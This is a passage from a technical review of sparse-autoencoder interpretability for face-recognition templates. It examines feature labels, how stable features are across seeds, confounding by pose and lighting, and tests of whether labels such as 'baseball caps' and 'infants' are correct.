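The autoencoders changed how often individual values are active. Each unit of the original templates and each principal component was active on about half of the photographs, as expected for numbers that vary around zero. The gated autoencoder produced a small group of features that fire often, much like the original units, and a larger group that fire on only 10 to 100 photographs each.

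Most of the rarely firing features that examiners could name each corresponded to one person. The firing rates are consistent with this, because Glint360K has an average of about 47 photographs for each of its roughly 360,000 people. Such features are also useful to an autoencoder, because a single dictionary vector pointing at a person's centre captures about 78 percent (0.88²) of the squared length of a template 28 degrees away, the average angle in one ArcFace network. Rot and colleagues regard these features as memorised training data. Such a feature is easy to label with the person's name, but a traveller could not learn from that label which trait the system recognised.

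The densely firing features are the greater obstacle, since examiners could name hardly any of them. The autoencoder seems to have separated part of the template into features that people can name, but left much of the rest about as hard to interpret as before.

### The labels

The published labels for AdaFace are "infants", "caricatures, comics", "overweight", "older men, beards", "baseball caps", "young male Asians", "bindi" and "bald white men". All but the last come from the JumpReLU autoencoder, which has 941 active features. The labels for SwinFace are "squinting", "eyeglasses", "dark hair, background", "Arab headdress", "nasolabial folds" (the creases between the nose and the corners of the mouth), "large forehead", "mouth obstructed" and "red cheeks".

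Several of these describe things a person can take off or put down, such as a cap, glasses or a microphone in front of the mouth. Their presence in the list shows that the template retains some of this information, although a network trained to recognise people should ideally ignore it. The information may even help with recognition in Glint360K if some people wear a cap in most of their pictures.

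Other labels combine demographic traits, such as "young male Asians" (age, sex and ethnicity) and "bald white men" (hair, ethnicity and sex). If such a feature contributed to a wrongful match, an investigator would have a lead on possible demographic bias, but the label alone would not show which of the three traits mattered.

Rot and colleagues also report that many concepts occur in both networks, although the networks had different training data and losses. The published lists don't support this, since no label appears in both. They may have based the claim on features they inspected but did not publish.

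### Fewer features or a faithful copy

Todorov and colleagues built SCOUT with dictionaries an eighth the size of FaceMINT's and only 32 active features per template on average. All of the features are live. The reconstructions are much less accurate than FaceMINT's. Their cosine similarity with the original templates is between 0.77 and 0.83, depending on the face network, which is an error of 34 to 40 degrees. FaceMINT's TopK autoencoders reach 0.9998 or better, an error of about 1 degree at most.

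Todorov and colleagues report errors of 0.0008 for SCOUT on AdaFace and 0.0003 for FaceMINT. These figures make this gap look much smaller than it is because they are calculated differently. If a template has length 1 and its reconstruction has a cosine of 0.774 with it, the total squared error is at least 1 − 0.774² = 0.40. Dividing by 512 gives 0.0008, so SCOUT's figure must be an average over the template's 512 numbers. FaceMINT's figure makes sense only as a total. Measured the same way, SCOUT's error is more than a thousand times as large as FaceMINT's.

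Todorov and colleagues accept the loss because they use the autoencoder to search for concepts, and a compact dictionary makes the search faster. They edit a template by adding a dictionary vector to the original, so the edited version keeps everything the code does not capture.

In FaceMINT's grid of settings, the error fell as the number of active features rose and the dictionary stayed the same size. For AdaFace templates, a TopK autoencoder with 50 active features had an error of 0.22, or about a quarter of the total. The error was 0.15 with 100 active features, 0.10 with 200, and almost zero with 400. Much of SCOUT's loss therefore probably comes from allowing so few active features, and a larger dictionary alone would not remove it.

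The choice matters for anyone who wants to describe a template in words. A person can read a list of 32 features, but those 32 leave out between 31 and 41 percent of the template's squared length, which could affect a close decision. FaceMINT's code leaves out almost nothing, but it lists 400 features, which is too many for a person to read, and most of them have no name.

### Would a second training run find the same features?

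A number called the seed determines the random weights an autoencoder starts from. If the dictionary reflected the face network's own features, every seed should lead to roughly the same dictionary vectors, but studies of other networks show that different seeds often lead to different ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on language models, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched the features of each pair as closely as possible and counted two features as shared if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30 percent were shared. Many of the others still had clear meanings, so an interpretable feature found in one run can be missing from the next.

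Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, went further and trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. For each feature, they measured how often a similar one appeared in the other runs. They called it stable if this happened in at least 95 percent of them and unstable if it happened in at most 5 percent. They then compared several types of autoencoder with 16,384 features each:

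| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The standard type is the most stable but reconstructs less accurately. Training longer improves stability only up to a point. About 8 percent of the TopK features were still unstable with ten times as much training data as in the main experiment.

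The unstable features matter less than you would expect from their number. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from the code, the reconstruction barely got worse, even though they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones fire less often. The unstable features also lay in much the same region of the space in every run, and only the individual directions within it changed.

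A simulation with known features reproduced this effect. Of 100 artificial features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Different runs found the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The problem resembles that of the template's units. Many sets of directions in a crowded plane reconstruct the data about equally well, and the seed determines which set the autoencoder learns.

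The closest evidence to face templates comes from general vision networks. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 with four different seeds. Even after the best possible pairing, the dictionary vectors from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. When they required every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real data points, the dictionaries became much more alike. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes that the constraint was the reason, because the constrained runs also shared their entire starting dictionary. That alone may well have made them end up similar. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically why separate runs are likely to differ, and propose a modified TopK autoencoder that is more stable and reconstructs better.

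Neither Ljubljana study of face templates reports a test with different seeds. FaceMINT's settings give some reason for concern, since Paulo and Belrose found that runs overlapped less with a larger dictionary or more active features. In the grid of settings for SwinFace, the TopK autoencoder with 100 active features used only 0.44 percent of its dictionary, about 290 features, while those with 50 and 200 used 52 and 94 percent. This looks more like an accident of a single run than an effect of the setting.

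SCOUT found a feature for "bald" in each of four face networks, but this doesn't show that its dictionaries are stable. The search picks whichever of 8,192 features best matches a word, so it could succeed every time even if the dictionary vectors differed considerably from run to run. A direct test would train SCOUT autoencoders on one face network with ten random seeds and compare their features. Each autoencoder takes about 20 minutes to train, so all ten would take less than four hours. The results would show whether two engineers explaining the same template would list the same features.

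Features with clear labels still need this test. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labelling still produced descriptions that scored well, but hardly any of the features reappeared with another seed. The same control would be worthwhile for faces. An untrained face network also responds to dark and bright areas of the image, so some of its features might well be labelled "baseball caps" or "dark hair, background".

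### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

The dictionary's size, which the researcher chooses, also affects how many features it contains and how detailed they are. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. "Eyeglasses", for example, might become "sunglasses", "thin frames" and "thick frames", though none of these four labels would be wrong.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell when a feature held information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose when the smaller dictionary already covered that information, because the reconstruction then included it twice. They found many features of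 both kinds, so small dictionaries miss some information and large ones partly repeat what the small ones contain.

Large dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. If the dictionary is large enough to have a feature for each of the nine combinations, a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the network keeps colour and shape separate, just as it favoured the single vector over the pair in the two-number example.

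FaceMINT's combined demographic labels, such as "young male Asians", may arise because the autoencoder is trained to represent each face with few features. With three age groups, two sexes and four ethnic groups, a dictionary needs nine features to describe each trait separately and 24 to cover every combination. A dictionary of 65,536 features has ample room for the combinations, and each face then activates one feature instead of three. The face network itself may store the three traits separately, or it may also combine them. An auditor looking for bias would need to know which, but cannot tell from the label.

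Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first to see whether one vector is a sum of simpler ones. They found that a feature for "Einstein" combined features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Applied to a face dictionary, the method might split a feature for "young male Asians" into its parts. It might also turn a feature for one person into a list of traits, which would be far more useful in an explanation than a name. Nobody seems to have tried this on face templates, or to have trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same face network. Comparing FaceMINT with SCOUT can't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because they also differ in the number of active features and the type of autoencoder.

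Todorov and colleagues report that SCOUT's dictionary vectors have an average similarity of about 0.05 to one another, and describe the features as diverse and non-redundant. Random vectors of 512 numbers would average about 0.035, so SCOUT's vectors are widely spread. But splitting would barely change an average over all pairs. If each of the 8,192 features had one near-duplicate, the average would rise by only about 0.0001.

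### Features that still mix several things

Sparse features are usually easier to understand than units, at least in general vision networks. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues showed people a mix of images for sparse features and ordinary units, and asked them to rate how interpretable each feature or unit was without telling them which was which. Both the researchers and 16 volunteers from outside the field rated the sparse features higher in every layer of the network.

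Splitting a template into sparse features reduces the mixing of concepts but does not eliminate it. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on a network that classifies aircraft. Several features corresponded to recognisable parts of a plane, but others still responded to a mixture of things.

For face templates, the only evidence on this point comes from the features that FaceMINT's examiners could not name. A densely firing feature with no visible pattern may be polysemantic, but it may also track a single property that people have no word for, such as a ratio between distances in the face. Rot and colleagues say that none of the original template units is interpretable by default, and they count the few features they could label as an improvement. They base their claim about the units mainly on the theory of superposition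 and did not inspect the units as they did the features. A blind comparison like the one by Kim, Kim and colleagues would be a fairer test. Two examiners could rate photographs for 200 units and 200 sparse features in random order, and comparing the share of each that they can name would show how much the autoencoder adds.

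## When pose, lighting and identity are mixed into a feature

A feature can have a clear label and still respond partly to how the photographer took the picture. SCOUT's "singing" feature could be an example, because photographs of singers tend to share an open mouth, a microphone, a raised chin and stage lighting. CLIP counts such a photograph as "singing" whichever of these the face network responds to, so a feature for stage lighting could get about as high an agreement score as one for open mouths.

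Statisticians call this confounding: two possible causes occur together, so the data can't show which one matters. Suppose a feature's value, before any cutoff, is

u = 1.0 × C + 0.6 × T

where C is 1 if the person wears a cap, T is 1 if the head is turned, and both are otherwise 0. Suppose also that 80 percent of the people in caps have turned heads, perhaps because sports photographers work from the side of the field, but only 20 percent of the others do. Photographs with a cap then average 1.48 and the rest 0.12. The difference is 1.36, and 0.36 of it comes from the pose. All the top photographs, with a value of 1.6, show both a cap and a turned head. An examiner will probably notice the caps and write "baseball caps".

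Activation maximisation has the same problem. For this feature, the program would push the image towards both a cap and a turned head. But a turned head doesn't prove that the feature responds to pose, because every picture of a face has some pose and lighting. The head may be turned because that makes another trait, such as a long nose, easier to see. Or the pose may have made no difference, and the program kept the one that emerged in its first few steps.

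### What a template retains about the photograph

Templates still contain information about pose and lighting after training. Whole templates contain a lot of information about viewpoint, even though single units contain very little.

In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016) tested two early face networks on 24,502 photographs and video frames of 500 people. A simple linear method predicted yaw from the templates to within 8.06 degrees for one network and 8.59 for the other. It also distinguished photographs from video frames in 87 and 93 percent of cases. The researchers had mirrored all left-facing images, so the yaw result shows that templates record how far a head is turned, but not whether they record the direction. Prediction was also made easier because the researchers split the images at random, so the same people,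 and probably frames from the same videos, appeared in both the training and the test images.

The same study found that the effect of pose depends on the person. For each of 38 people with many frontal and profile pictures, the researchers counted how many of one network's 320 template units differed reliably between the two views. Up to 55 percent of the units differed for some people, but fewer than 10 percent did for the singer Bono and for George W. Bush. The researchers had instead expected some units to depend on viewpoint for everyone and others for no one. A researcher who checks a feature for pose on one person's photographs therefore can't assume that the result holds for other people.

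Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, had better control because they rendered their own images from laser scans of 140 heads. They showed each head from five angles, from frontal to 60 degrees, under both diffuse light and a spotlight. A 101-layer face network then computed templates for the 1,400 images. From these templates, a linear formula predicted yaw with an average error of 6.3 degrees on heads not used to fit it, compared with 17 degrees for answering "30 degrees" every time. A linear classifier recognised the type of lighting in 95 percent of images, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A second network with a different design gave similar results, 7.3 degrees and 97 percent.

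In a map that places similar templates close together, each person's images formed a cluster. Within each cluster, the images separated into two groups by type of lighting, and each group was ordered by yaw. This arrangement explains how a network can recognise people reliably and still record pose and lighting, since changes in either move a template within a person's cluster but rarely out of it.

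The nesting broke down for less distinctive faces. Hill and colleagues morphed each face towards the average of all the heads. When only a quarter of a face's distinctiveness remained, the network could barely distinguish people, and many images grouped by sex, lighting and viewpoint instead of by person. This could matter for activation maximisation, which may produce a face that resembles nobody in particular. If the network responds to that face as it does to the near-average heads, pose and lighting will affect its template more than they would a real photograph's.

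### Directions for pose and lighting

A feature picks up pose if its direction overlaps with the direction in which templates move when a head turns. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues (2024) looked for such directions in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*. They used Multi-PIE, a collection of more than 750,000 photographs of 337 people, taken in a laboratory at set angles and under set lighting.

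The researchers averaged the templates of all photographs at a given angle and subtracted the average for frontal photographs. The same people appear at every angle, so their identities largely cancel out and the difference describes the effect of pose. The researchers then added this difference to the template of someone from another collection and used a decoder network to turn the result back into a picture. For two networks trained with an ordinary classification loss, the decoded face turned and otherwise changed little, but it turned less for a network trained with the ArcFace loss.

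Pose follows a curve rather than a straight line, however. On a two-dimensional map, the average templates for the five angles between −30 and 30 degrees formed a horseshoe in all three networks. One axis of the horseshoe runs from heads turned left to heads turned right. The other separates frontal heads from turned ones, so a feature along it would respond equally to left and right turns. The curve probably also explains why a single direction, fitted by linear regression, gave the intended change of pose in only one of the three networks.

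Lighting was harder to separate from the face. In the ArcFace network, the average templates for different lighting angles formed a circle. The direction that regression found for this network changed where the light came from in the decoded picture, but also changed other facial features. In the two other networks, light from the left and light from the right followed separate, roughly parallel paths. Plesh and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the loss shapes the layout more than the architecture does. But the ArcFace network was also trained on different photographs, which could equally explain the circle. Plesh and colleagues also judged the decoded pictures by eye, and the decoder may add or hide changes.

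Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, measured the effect of such changes without a decoder. Their measure, the invariance energy, is

E = average of [ 1 − v(e) · v(e′) ]

where e and e′ are nearby templates from different images of one person. The arrow v(e) shows the direction in which e moves when one attribute, such as head angle, changes slightly. It always has length 1. If all the templates move in the same direction, the energy is 0. If they move at right angles to one another on average, it is 1, and the maximum is 2.

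Suppose turning the head a little moves one template by (0.03, 0.04) and a nearby one by (0.04, 0.03). Scaled to length 1, these movements are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.96, and the energy is 0.04. If more contrast moves the first template by (0.01, 0) and the second by (0, 0.01), the energy is 1. Leroy and colleagues interpret low energy as sensitivity, because the network responds consistently to the change, and high energy as invariance. They compare learning to ignore an attribute to crumpling a sheet of paper, which leaves neighbouring points facing in all directions.

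An image generator produced more than 120,000 images of 40 artificial people, varying head angle, age, hair colour, illumination and expression one at a time. Simple image processing varied brightness, hue and image quality. Lower energy means that a network is more sensitive to an attribute. FaceNet (an older network), ArcFace and AdaFace all had the lowest energy for head angle and age, and the highest for contrast and illumination. FaceNet was the most sensitive of the three to every attribute, and AdaFace was slightly more sensitive than ArcFace to hair colour and hue.

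As a check, the researchers trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on artificial faces that varied in only one attribute. For every attribute, the energy was highest after training on faces that varied in that attribute, as expected if the energy measures invariance.

The energy does not measure how far a template moves, though. It would still be 1 if both contrast shifts in the example were ten times as long. High energy for illumination is therefore consistent with the 95 percent accuracy that Hill and colleagues found for lighting. A change of light may move templates in different directions depending on where they start, as it would on the circle in the ArcFace network, and still leave clear traces. The result suggests that pose is the greater risk when labelling features, because it pushes nearby templates the same way and so can consistently raise or lower a feature along that direction.

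### FaceMINT's check on pose

Rot and colleagues, unusually, checked labelled features for this problem. For each of their sixteen features, they estimated the yaw of the 256 photographs with the highest activations and the 256 with the lowest. They report no statistically significant difference in yaw between the two sets for any feature, but do not say which test they used.

The average yaw of every set is within 5 degrees of frontal. But left and right turns have opposite signs, so they cancel. Ten heads turned 30 degrees to the left and ten turned 30 degrees to the right have an average yaw of 0, just like twenty frontal heads. A feature that responds to turns in both directions, as the horseshoe allows, would pass a comparison of averages. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the yaw values spread, would reveal it. Rot and colleagues report this figure too, and squaring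 it gives the variance:

| Feature | Spread, top | Spread, bottom | Variance ratio, top ÷ bottom | People in top 256 | Most photographs of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball caps | 28.3° | 20.1° | 1.98 | 108 | 61 |
| Bald white men | 17.4° | 28.0° | 0.39 | 246 | 3 |
| Infants | 14.0° | 20.1° | 0.49 | 122 | 8 |
| Older men, beards | 13.4° | 19.6° | 0.46 | 65 | 77 |
| Eyeglasses | 20.5° | 21.9° | 0.88 | 128 | 26 |

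The ratio is outside the range from 0.78 to 1.28 for eight of the sixteen features. If the photographs were independent and yaw followed a bell curve, we would expect a ratio outside that range by chance for only about one feature in twenty.

However, photographs of the same person are not independent, and one person supplies 61 of the 256 cap photographs. If that person usually looks to the side, perhaps because all the pictures come from the same few games, the spread reflects those games more than the feature. If each person had the same yaw in all of their pictures, the 256 photographs would count as at most 16 independent ones, and a ratio of 1.98 would be borderline. The actual case lies somewhere between this and full independence, so the evidence that the cap feature depends on pose is suggestive at best.

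The result for infants is more robust. No infant appears more than eight times, so even in the extreme case the photographs provide as much information as at least 49 independent ones. With that many, chance would rarely make one variance more than about 1.6 times the other, but the bottom variance is twice the top one. The top infants therefore face the camera more often than people in the comparison set. Parents may photograph babies from the front, or the feature may respond less when a baby looks away, in which case "infants facing the camera" would be a better label.

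The ratio for bald white men is the most extreme but the least informative. The top photographs have an ordinary spread, but the bottom set has a spread of 28.0 degrees, while the other fifteen bottom sets range from 16.5 to 22.0. Nearly all photographs tie at zero, so the bottom set may include many turned heads for a reason unrelated to baldness, such as the order of the files.

A better check would compare the top photographs with the whole collection, measure how far the head is turned (yaw) regardless of direction, and include only one photograph per person. It would need yaw estimates for a large random sample, but no new photographs.

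Rot and colleagues say only that they could not identify any apparent pattern in lighting or background, and they report no measurement of either. One of their own labels, "dark hair, background", suggests that at least one feature responds to the background. Measurement would also help with the label "red cheeks", because warm light or a camera's colour settings can redden a face. Even a crude measure would be useful, such as the difference in brightness between the left and right halves of each crop. As with yaw, this would have to be an absolute value so that light from the two sides doesn't cancel.

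### When one person fills the list

Identity can mislead an examiner in the same way. The 256 top photographs for "bindi" show only 41 people, one of whom appears in 92 of the photographs. For "dark hair, background", one person appears in 106 of the 256.

The bindi feature might respond to the mark on the forehead, or to something else about the person in those 92 pictures, such as face shape or make-up. The examiners' majority rule does little to distinguish these possibilities. If that person wears a bindi in all 92 pictures, a majority of 129 requires only 37 photographs of other people wearing one. Rot and colleagues also edited the mark out of photographs, which is a more direct test of whether the feature responds to the mark itself.

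Averaged over the sixteen features, the top photographs show 144 different people and the bottom ones show 196. The difference of 52 people is about 2.9 times its standard error, and chance would produce one that large only about 1 percent of the time. It therefore appears significant, although Rot and colleagues conclude that the features are slightly, but not significantly, more focused on individuals than a random sample. The features also differ greatly from one another. The top photographs for "bald white men" show 246 people, about as many as possible, so identity can hardly explain what they share.

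Limiting the list to one photograph per person, as Todorov and colleagues do, prevents one face from dominating. Pose and lighting can still affect which images appear, because photographs of many singers can share the same stage lights.

### Matched photographs

The most direct control is to compare photographs that differ in the trait but not in pose or lighting. In the cap example, a researcher would compare frontal faces with and without a cap, then turned faces with and without one. Both comparisons give a difference of 1.0, the true effect of the cap, instead of 1.36. Comparing frontal and turned faces without caps gives the effect of pose, 0.6.

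The laboratory photographs that Plesh and colleagues used would also allow a quick test of every feature in a dictionary. If d is the average change in the template when a head turns by 30 degrees, a feature with encoder weights w changes, before any cutoff, by

w · d

on average. Suppose w is (0.8, 0.6), turning the head shifts the template by (0.1, 0.2), and putting on a cap shifts it by (0.5, 0.5). The turn then raises the feature by 0.2 and the cap raises it by 0.7, so the feature mostly measures caps but also picks up pose. Because of the horseshoe, a researcher would have to repeat the calculation for each angle, and for each lighting direction as well. Even for 65,536 features this takes very little computing. Nobody seems to have done it for FaceMINT's or SCOUT's features.

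A stricter test leaves one viewpoint out of training. Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, used photographs of 70 people with seven facial expressions, taken at set angles. They trained a simple classifier on a network's internal values for two of three viewpoints and tested it on the third. A classifier that has only learned what a smile looks like from the front will fail. They found that the features that distinguish people and those that distinguish expressions overlapped less and less from layer to layer. However, their network was very different from a modern verification system. It used grey images of 48 by 48 pixels and picked the right celebrity out of 1,503 only 26.5 percent of the time.

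### Rendered faces

With rendered faces, a researcher can change one setting and keep everything else fixed. Some renderers, such as the one in *Training Deep Face Recognition Systems with Synthetic Data* (2018), have separate controls for yaw, pitch, roll and lighting.

A network trained on photographs may not treat rendered faces in the same way. Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* by giving networks a known weakness. They trained one face network on about 491,000 photographs, a second without the heads turned far to one side, and a third without those turned far to the other. They then rendered 25 artificial people, keeping each face's shape, skin texture and expression fixed, and compared a frontal image with images at other angles. All three networks gave nearly the same scores for frontal faces. For turned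 heads, each weakened network scored lowest on the side missing from its training photographs, so the rendered faces revealed a real gap in the training data.

Other researchers have applied this kind of control to whole templates or match scores. Hill and colleagues used laser scans, and *MorphGAN* (2020) used a generator that keeps a person's identity fixed while varying either pose or one part of the expression. But nobody seems to have used rendered faces to test a labelled sparse feature, for instance by turning an artificial infant's head and recording the value of the "infants" feature at each angle.

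The head's 3D shape also has to stay fixed. A common shortcut is to fit an ordinary photograph onto a standard 3D head and rotate it. *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance* (2022) found that using different 3D heads for the same photograph changed the apparent identity more as the face turned away from the camera, because a profile shows more of the head's shape. An experiment meant to vary only pose would then vary identity too.

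### Computing an image with pose and lighting fixed

Activation maximisation can include the same control if the program builds its images with a renderer. If G(z, p, l) is the picture of a face with shape and skin texture z, pose p and lighting l, the program looks for

z* = arg max over z of the average of aᵢ(G(z, p, l))

where the average covers a fixed set of poses and lights. The program can change only z, so it can't raise the activation by turning the head or moving the lamp. The result is one face that excites the feature well across all these conditions. Running the search separately for each pose would show whether the feature needs a particular view. If the program reaches a high activation for frontal faces but not for profiles, the label should say so.

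FaceMINT's four image parameterisations have no separate settings for pose or lighting, so they can't do this. The closest work is by Ruiz and colleagues, who search a renderer's settings for faces that a network fails to recognise. Their trial-and-error search needs no gradients through the renderer, so it could target a feature's value instead of a recognition error. No one appears to have tried this on the features of a verification network.

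The program can also find only what the renderer can draw. The renderer that Ruiz and colleagues used has settings for head shape, skin, expression, pose and light, but none for caps or glasses. A trained image generator could draw these, but its contribution would be hard to separate from the face network's, as Fel and colleagues warn. Matched photographs are therefore the safer control for features such as "baseball caps" and "eyeglasses".

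## Testing whether a label is right

A label such as "baseball caps" is a guess about what a feature responds to. Researchers have tested such guesses on face templates by asking other people what the top photographs share, running classifiers on those photographs, editing the photographs, and editing the templates.

Asking people and running classifiers are correlational tests, which check whether caps and high feature values occur together. Editing is a causal test, because the researcher changes one thing and measures the effect on another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that a network can contain information that plays no part in its output, and that even when an edit changes the output, the edited part's function may remain unclear. In one of their examples, briefly silencing a song area in a zebra finch's brain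 stops the bird from singing, but birds that lose the area permanently soon recover. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other circuits, so its effect exaggerated the area's own role in singing.

### What 89 people saw in the photographs

Rot and colleagues surveyed 89 people, nine of them experts in biometrics, whom they found through their research groups and social media. Participants looked at the top-activating photographs for a feature and described in their own words what the faces had in common. The researchers then decided whether each description matched their label. If the deep image prior had produced an image for the feature, participants also judged whether it showed the concept they had named. The last column counts only those whose description matched the label:

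| Label | Network | Description matched | Computed image fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | AdaFace | 98.9% | 100% |
| Infants | AdaFace | 97.7% | 100% |
| Older men, beards | AdaFace | 97.7% | 86.5% |
| Bald white men | AdaFace | 97.7% | 70.1% |
| Young male Asians | AdaFace | 95.5% | 88.2% |
| Mouth obstructed | SwinFace | 95.5% | no image |
| Bindi | AdaFace | 88.8% | 46.8% |
| Overweight | AdaFace | 59.6% | no image |
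| Squinting | SwinFace | 24.7% | 57.1% |
| Red cheeks | SwinFace | 19.1% | 66.6% |
| Large forehead | SwinFace | 16.9% | no image |

Most participants recognised most of the concepts, so the two examiners are unlikely to have imagined them. But recognition was poor for three of the four SwinFace labels. Only 15 of the 89 participants saw large foreheads, while others wrote "pointy nose", "dark eyes" or "weird stare" about the same photographs. The two examiners had independently agreed on that label, so their agreement is evidently not a strict test. Rot and colleagues say that every rate is above chance, but free-text descriptions have no obvious chance level.

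They also marked the answers generously, counting "bald" as a match for "bald white men" and "elliptical head shape" as a match for "large forehead". The 97.7 percent for "bald white men" is therefore better evidence for "bald" than for "white" or "men".

The ratings of the computed images are harder to interpret. Participants had already studied the photographs and named a concept, so they knew what to look for. The researchers don't report mixing in images computed for other features, which would have shown how readily people say yes to an unrelated image. The perfect score for "caricatures, comics" may mean little, because a computed image tends to look drawn regardless of the feature. Fewer than half of the people who had spotted the bindis in the photographs also saw them in the computed image.

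Rot and colleagues suggest that features people can identify are also easier to visualise. They report a correlation of 0.455 between the matching rate and success in computing an image, with p = 0.16. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six.

The choice of features also weakens the evidence. The results cover eleven of the sixteen labelled features, and none of the five missing ones has a computed image. Three of the missing features, "baseball caps", "eyeglasses" and "Arab headdress", are easy to recognise. The average matching rate was 78 percent for features with an image and 57 percent for those without. If the results had included these three and 95 percent of participants had recognised them, the average for features without an image would have been 76 percent, almost the same as for those with one.

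### What classifiers found

A classifier can check hundreds of photographs, and its output doesn't depend on the proposed label. Rot and colleagues ran classifiers on the 256 photographs with the highest values of a feature and the 256 with the lowest. They used FairFace to estimate age and DeepFace to estimate sex and ethnicity. Where no suitable classifier existed, they used CLIP with phrases such as "a cartoon drawing of a face".

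| Label | Classifier result | Top 256 | Bottom 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | aged 0 to 2 | 239 | 0 |
| Older men, beards | aged 60 or over | 256 | 10 |
| Young male Asians | Asian | 250 | 48 |
| Young male Asians | male | 244 | 145 |
| Young male Asians | under 30 | 256 | 151 |
| Bald white men | white | 172 | 92 |
| Overweight | CLIP score above 0.8 | 255 | 2 |
| Baseball caps | CLIP score above 0.8 | 234 | 20 |

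The bottom photographs show how common a trait is when the feature is inactive. For "infants", the contrast is very clear. For "young male Asians", the classifier results strongly support "Asian", but 59 percent of the bottom photographs also show people under 30, so the evidence for "young" is weaker.

The word "white" in "bald white men" has the weakest support, since DeepFace assigned a third of the top photographs to other groups. The comparison set for this label probably isn't a random sample of the collection. DeepFace classified 90 of its 256 faces as Black, against 18 in the comparison set for "young male Asians", and its faces also had an unusually wide spread of yaw.

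CLIP also makes mistakes. Rot and colleagues found no baseball caps in the bottom photographs for the baseball-cap feature, yet CLIP scored 20 of them above 0.8. For "caricatures, comics", the published chart shows the drawings as having a low probability of being drawings, presumably because its axis shows the probability of a real photograph. The researchers also used different cutoffs for the three CLIP concepts (0.2, 0.7 and 0.8) without explaining how they chose them. Choosing a cutoff after seeing the scores can make two groups look better separated than they are.

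All seven features in this test come from AdaFace, so the test doesn't provide a second check of the three SwinFace labels that most survey participants didn't reproduce. Those labels needed a second check most.

Even a perfect classifier could only identify what the top photographs share. If the cap feature responded only to the shadow a brim casts across the eyes, the classifier would still support the label "baseball caps", just as CLIP could support "singing" for a feature that responds to stage lighting. More photographs wouldn't help, because the shadow and the cap would appear together in those too. A researcher has to separate the two by removing the cap and leaving the shadow, or removing the shadow and leaving the cap.

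### Editing the photograph

Rot and colleagues edited photographs for five features and ran the originals and the edited versions through the network. They removed beards, caps, glasses and bindis, and gave bald men hair. Template similarity in the table is the cosine similarity between the original and the edited photograph:

| Feature | Edit | Pairs | Value before | Value after | Template similarity |
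|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men, beards | beard removed | 16 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Bald white men | hair added | 16 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Baseball caps | cap removed | 16 | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Eyeglasses | glasses removed | 16 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Bindi | bindi removed | 62 | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

This is much better evidence than the survey or the classifiers can give. The feature switched off even though the person, pose and background were meant to stay the same, so none of these can be enough to activate it. This matters for caps because turned heads or one frequently pictured person could otherwise have explained the top photographs.

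Pose could still contribute to the cap feature, because the autoencoder sets small values to zero. In the earlier example, a cap adds 1.0 to the feature and a turned head adds 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, removing the cap from a turned head takes the value from 1.6 to 0, because the remaining 0.6 is below the threshold. Reporting the values before the threshold is applied would reveal the contribution from pose.

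Each edit tested only part of a label. Removing a beard shows that the feature requires the beard, but not whether it also requires an old or male face. The edits also don't show whether the named trait is enough to activate the feature. A researcher could test this by drawing a bindi on people without one or adding beards to young men.

The bindi results are the most puzzling. Without the bindi, the feature kept more than a fifth of its value on average, so it may also respond to something that often accompanies a bindi, such as jewellery or a particular person's face. Removing the bindi also moved the template further than removing a cap did, even though a bindi covers only a small part of the picture. The network may rely heavily on the bindi, or the editing may have changed more of the face than intended.

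The researchers report no control edit, such as adding glasses or a cap to the same men. One would make the results more convincing, because the labelled features fire so rarely that almost any large change to a face might switch one off. If the beard feature stayed near 1.67 after the control edit, the missing beard would be a more likely cause of the drop.

### Did only the named feature change?

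Rot and colleagues make the stronger claim that the edits switched off the named feature and left the others active. They base this on the number of active features, which fell by between zero and two on average. For the beard edit, it fell from 942 to 940.

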